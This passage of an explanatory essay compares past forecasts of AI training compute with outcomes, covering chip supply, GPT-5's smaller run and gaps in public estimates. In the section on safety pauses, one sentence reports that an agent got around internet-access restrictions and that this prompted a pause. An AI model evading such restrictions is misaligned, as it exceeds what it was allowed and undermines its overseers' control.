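| End of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁷ | No newer estimate |

Grok 4 was three times larger than expected, or about ten months ahead of schedule, if growth is measured from Llama 3.1, but it was exactly on schedule if growth is measured from GPT-4. The forecast was therefore about right in July 2025, and perhaps a little low.

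In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The forecast's growth path from Llama 3.1 had passed Grok 4's compute in May, so the largest known run had fallen from ahead of the forecast to behind it, although the compute estimates had not changed. Developers may have trained larger models since Grok 4 without disclosing them, so whether growth has kept pace with the forecast is unverified.

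The Grok 4 figure is also uncertain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* casts doubt on claims that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP and mentions other estimates closer to 10²⁶. If the lower figure is right, Grok 4 was behind schedule from either starting point.

The best models have also used much less compute than the largest ones. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its training compute. Growth of 4× a year would have meant 32 times as much, so a forecast that applied that rate to the best models would have been too high by a factor of ten or more. Some developers did train larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but these didn't clearly beat competitors' best models.

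### How AI 2027 graded itself

AI 2027's scenario included a public model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2025. At one point, traders in Manifold's market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave this a 28% chance.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's early 2026 review of its own forecasts, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed, but compute growth was mostly on pace. The 65% is an average across categories, and it rises to 75% if every prediction counts equally. Since seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, the higher average suggests that those probably did better than the rest.

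The forecast for the largest training run was the likely exception. The AI Futures Project was extremely uncertain, but its best guess was that no leading company had used substantially more compute than OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. If Grok 4 was the largest run of 2025, the prediction of 10²⁷ FLOP was too high by a factor of two. At 5× growth a year, that puts the largest run about five months behind the forecast.

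Outside estimates support the favourable grade for the other compute predictions. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4× a year, and Epoch AI estimates 3.2× to 4.5× for OpenAI in 2025, depending on the method. AI 2027 also predicted that companies would shift compute from pre-training towards research and post-training, so a company could have as many chips as predicted without doing as large a training run.

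The AI Futures Project expects compute growth to slow. If events continued at 65% of the predicted speed, AI would progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff shifts that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The scorecard

| Forecast | Prediction | What happened | Was chip supply the cause? |
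|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 10× growth a year could last several more years | Less than one doubling from 2018 to 2021 | No, developers slowed their spending |
| Carey, 2018 | 10× growth must end within 3.5–10 years | It ended almost immediately | No, and spending stayed far below his limit |
| Cotra, 2020 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | No significant error |
| CSET, 2022 | Growth will slow and efficiency will matter more | Growth of about 5× a year since 2020 | No, supply allowed fast growth |
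| XPT, 2022 | $35–60 million for the largest run by the end of 2024 | Probably $200–500 million | No, spending was higher than expected |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 4× growth a year | On or ahead of schedule in July 2025, unverified since | Unclear |
| AI 2027, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2025 | Probably about half that | Partly, for some laboratories |

### Did chip production fall short?

If a chip shortage had held training runs below the forecasts, we would expect chip production to have fallen short too. For the most part, it didn't. When Epoch AI made its 2024 estimate, TSMC planned to expand its CoWoS packaging capacity by 60% a year until 2026. Starting from the 35,000–40,000 wafers a month it had at the end of 2024, two years of such growth gives:

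35,000 × 1.6² ≈ 90,000

40,000 × 1.6² ≈ 102,000

Analysts expected TSMC to reach 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026, so packaging was on plan or slightly ahead.

Forecasts of total computing capacity also did well. Chip output has grown at close to the middle of the range of rates Epoch AI projected in 2024. AI 2027 projected that world compute would grow 2.25× a year, but it tripled in 2025.

Chips stayed scarce during this period because demand grew even faster than planned supply. Forecasters who relied on suppliers' plans had already accounted for most of the limit on supply, so the shortage alone was no reason to lower their forecasts.

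The largest data centres kept growing as well. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, lists New Carlisle, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus among the sites that have held the record since xAI opened its first Colossus. By November 2026, Colossus 2 had about 1.5 million H100e. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could repeat the whole Grok 4 run in:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.5 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 830,000 seconds, or about 10 days

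xAI could therefore have trained a much larger model by then if it had been willing to take the chips away from other work.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

It is hard to tell whether a developer used less compute because chips were scarce or by choice. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI mainly describes as a choice. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, as for post-training, in which it practises particular skills. Around September 2024, new methods for teaching models to reason made post-training much more productive.

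Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could now get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would need only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Total development costs might not fall, because the new methods require many experiments.

OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but experiments on a large model take longer and use more chips, and OpenAI would have needed more high-quality training tasks. It was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models were better at coding than OpenAI's. So OpenAI used a smaller model and released GPT-5 in August 2025.

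The publication Transformer puts more weight on chip scarcity. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a training run this large would take at least 200,000 of them. He thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" to commit about half of the company's GPUs for three months.

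The training run may have needed even more chips. If H100s ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed, finishing in 90 days would take about 320,000 of them. Transformer cites an estimate that serving users took 44% of OpenAI's compute, which would leave only about 280,000 GPUs for all training and experiments.

The two accounts are not independent, because You gave feedback on Epoch AI's article and the Transformer article's author copy-edited it. They also answer slightly different questions. A shortage of chips probably explains why OpenAI didn't attempt a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. It doesn't fully explain why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI had already carried out a run of GPT-4.5's size. With far more chips, OpenAI might have trained a larger model and run all its experiments too, so scarcity still affected the choice.

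You also doubts that developers could have kept the old pattern going. To use 100 times more compute every two years, a developer would have to expand its capacity tenfold a year, the same rate that proved unsustainable after 2018. A hundredfold increase every three years would need a little under fivefold growth a year, which he thinks might be feasible. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, says developers also wait because they want to get the algorithms right before they commit to a long and expensive run.

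Epoch AI expected the move to smaller runs to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months, and developers would then need larger total runs to keep improving at the same rate. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, although shortages of data or training tasks could prevent this. Josh You expected no pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

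OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but later that month Grok 4 was still at the top of Epoch AI's list of known training runs. Outsiders can't yet tell whether either prediction was right.

### Runs that stopped for safety reasons

Some training in 2026 stopped for reasons unrelated to chip supply. In August, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks because of safety concerns. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, it announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, Press Trust of India reported.

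A pause of a few weeks would barely affect the accuracy of a compute forecast. If training compute grows 4× a year, a two-week delay leaves the largest run about 5% smaller than planned. A six-month delay would leave it half as large, and a forecaster who didn't know about the pause could easily blame a chip shortage for the difference.

### What outsiders can't see

In 2018, OpenAI could calculate the training compute for most important models from published details, and aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three. Analysts now often have much less information. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a plausible range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, based on comments from Anthropic that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If training compute grew 4× a year, it would take 19 months to get from the bottom of that range to the top.

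Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but labels the figure speculative. The estimate rests partly on the assumption that Anthropic used much more compute than it had for an earlier, smaller model, so it is weak evidence that compute grew.

Secrecy also makes it harder to check forecasts of the number of large models. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. It can count only models whose compute it can estimate, so its count could fall short of the projection even if developers trained as many as expected.

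Analysts also have to decide what counts as one training run. The AI Futures Project notes that outsiders generally believe GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all continue from the same base model, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. An analyst could include the base model's compute in each model's total or count only the compute OpenAI added later. Similarly, Epoch AI points out that if a large model generates synthetic training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could arguably include the compute used to train the large one.

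Forecasters also define their dates differently. Cotra's dates refer to when a developer completes a training run of a given size, which may be well before anyone outside the company hears about it.
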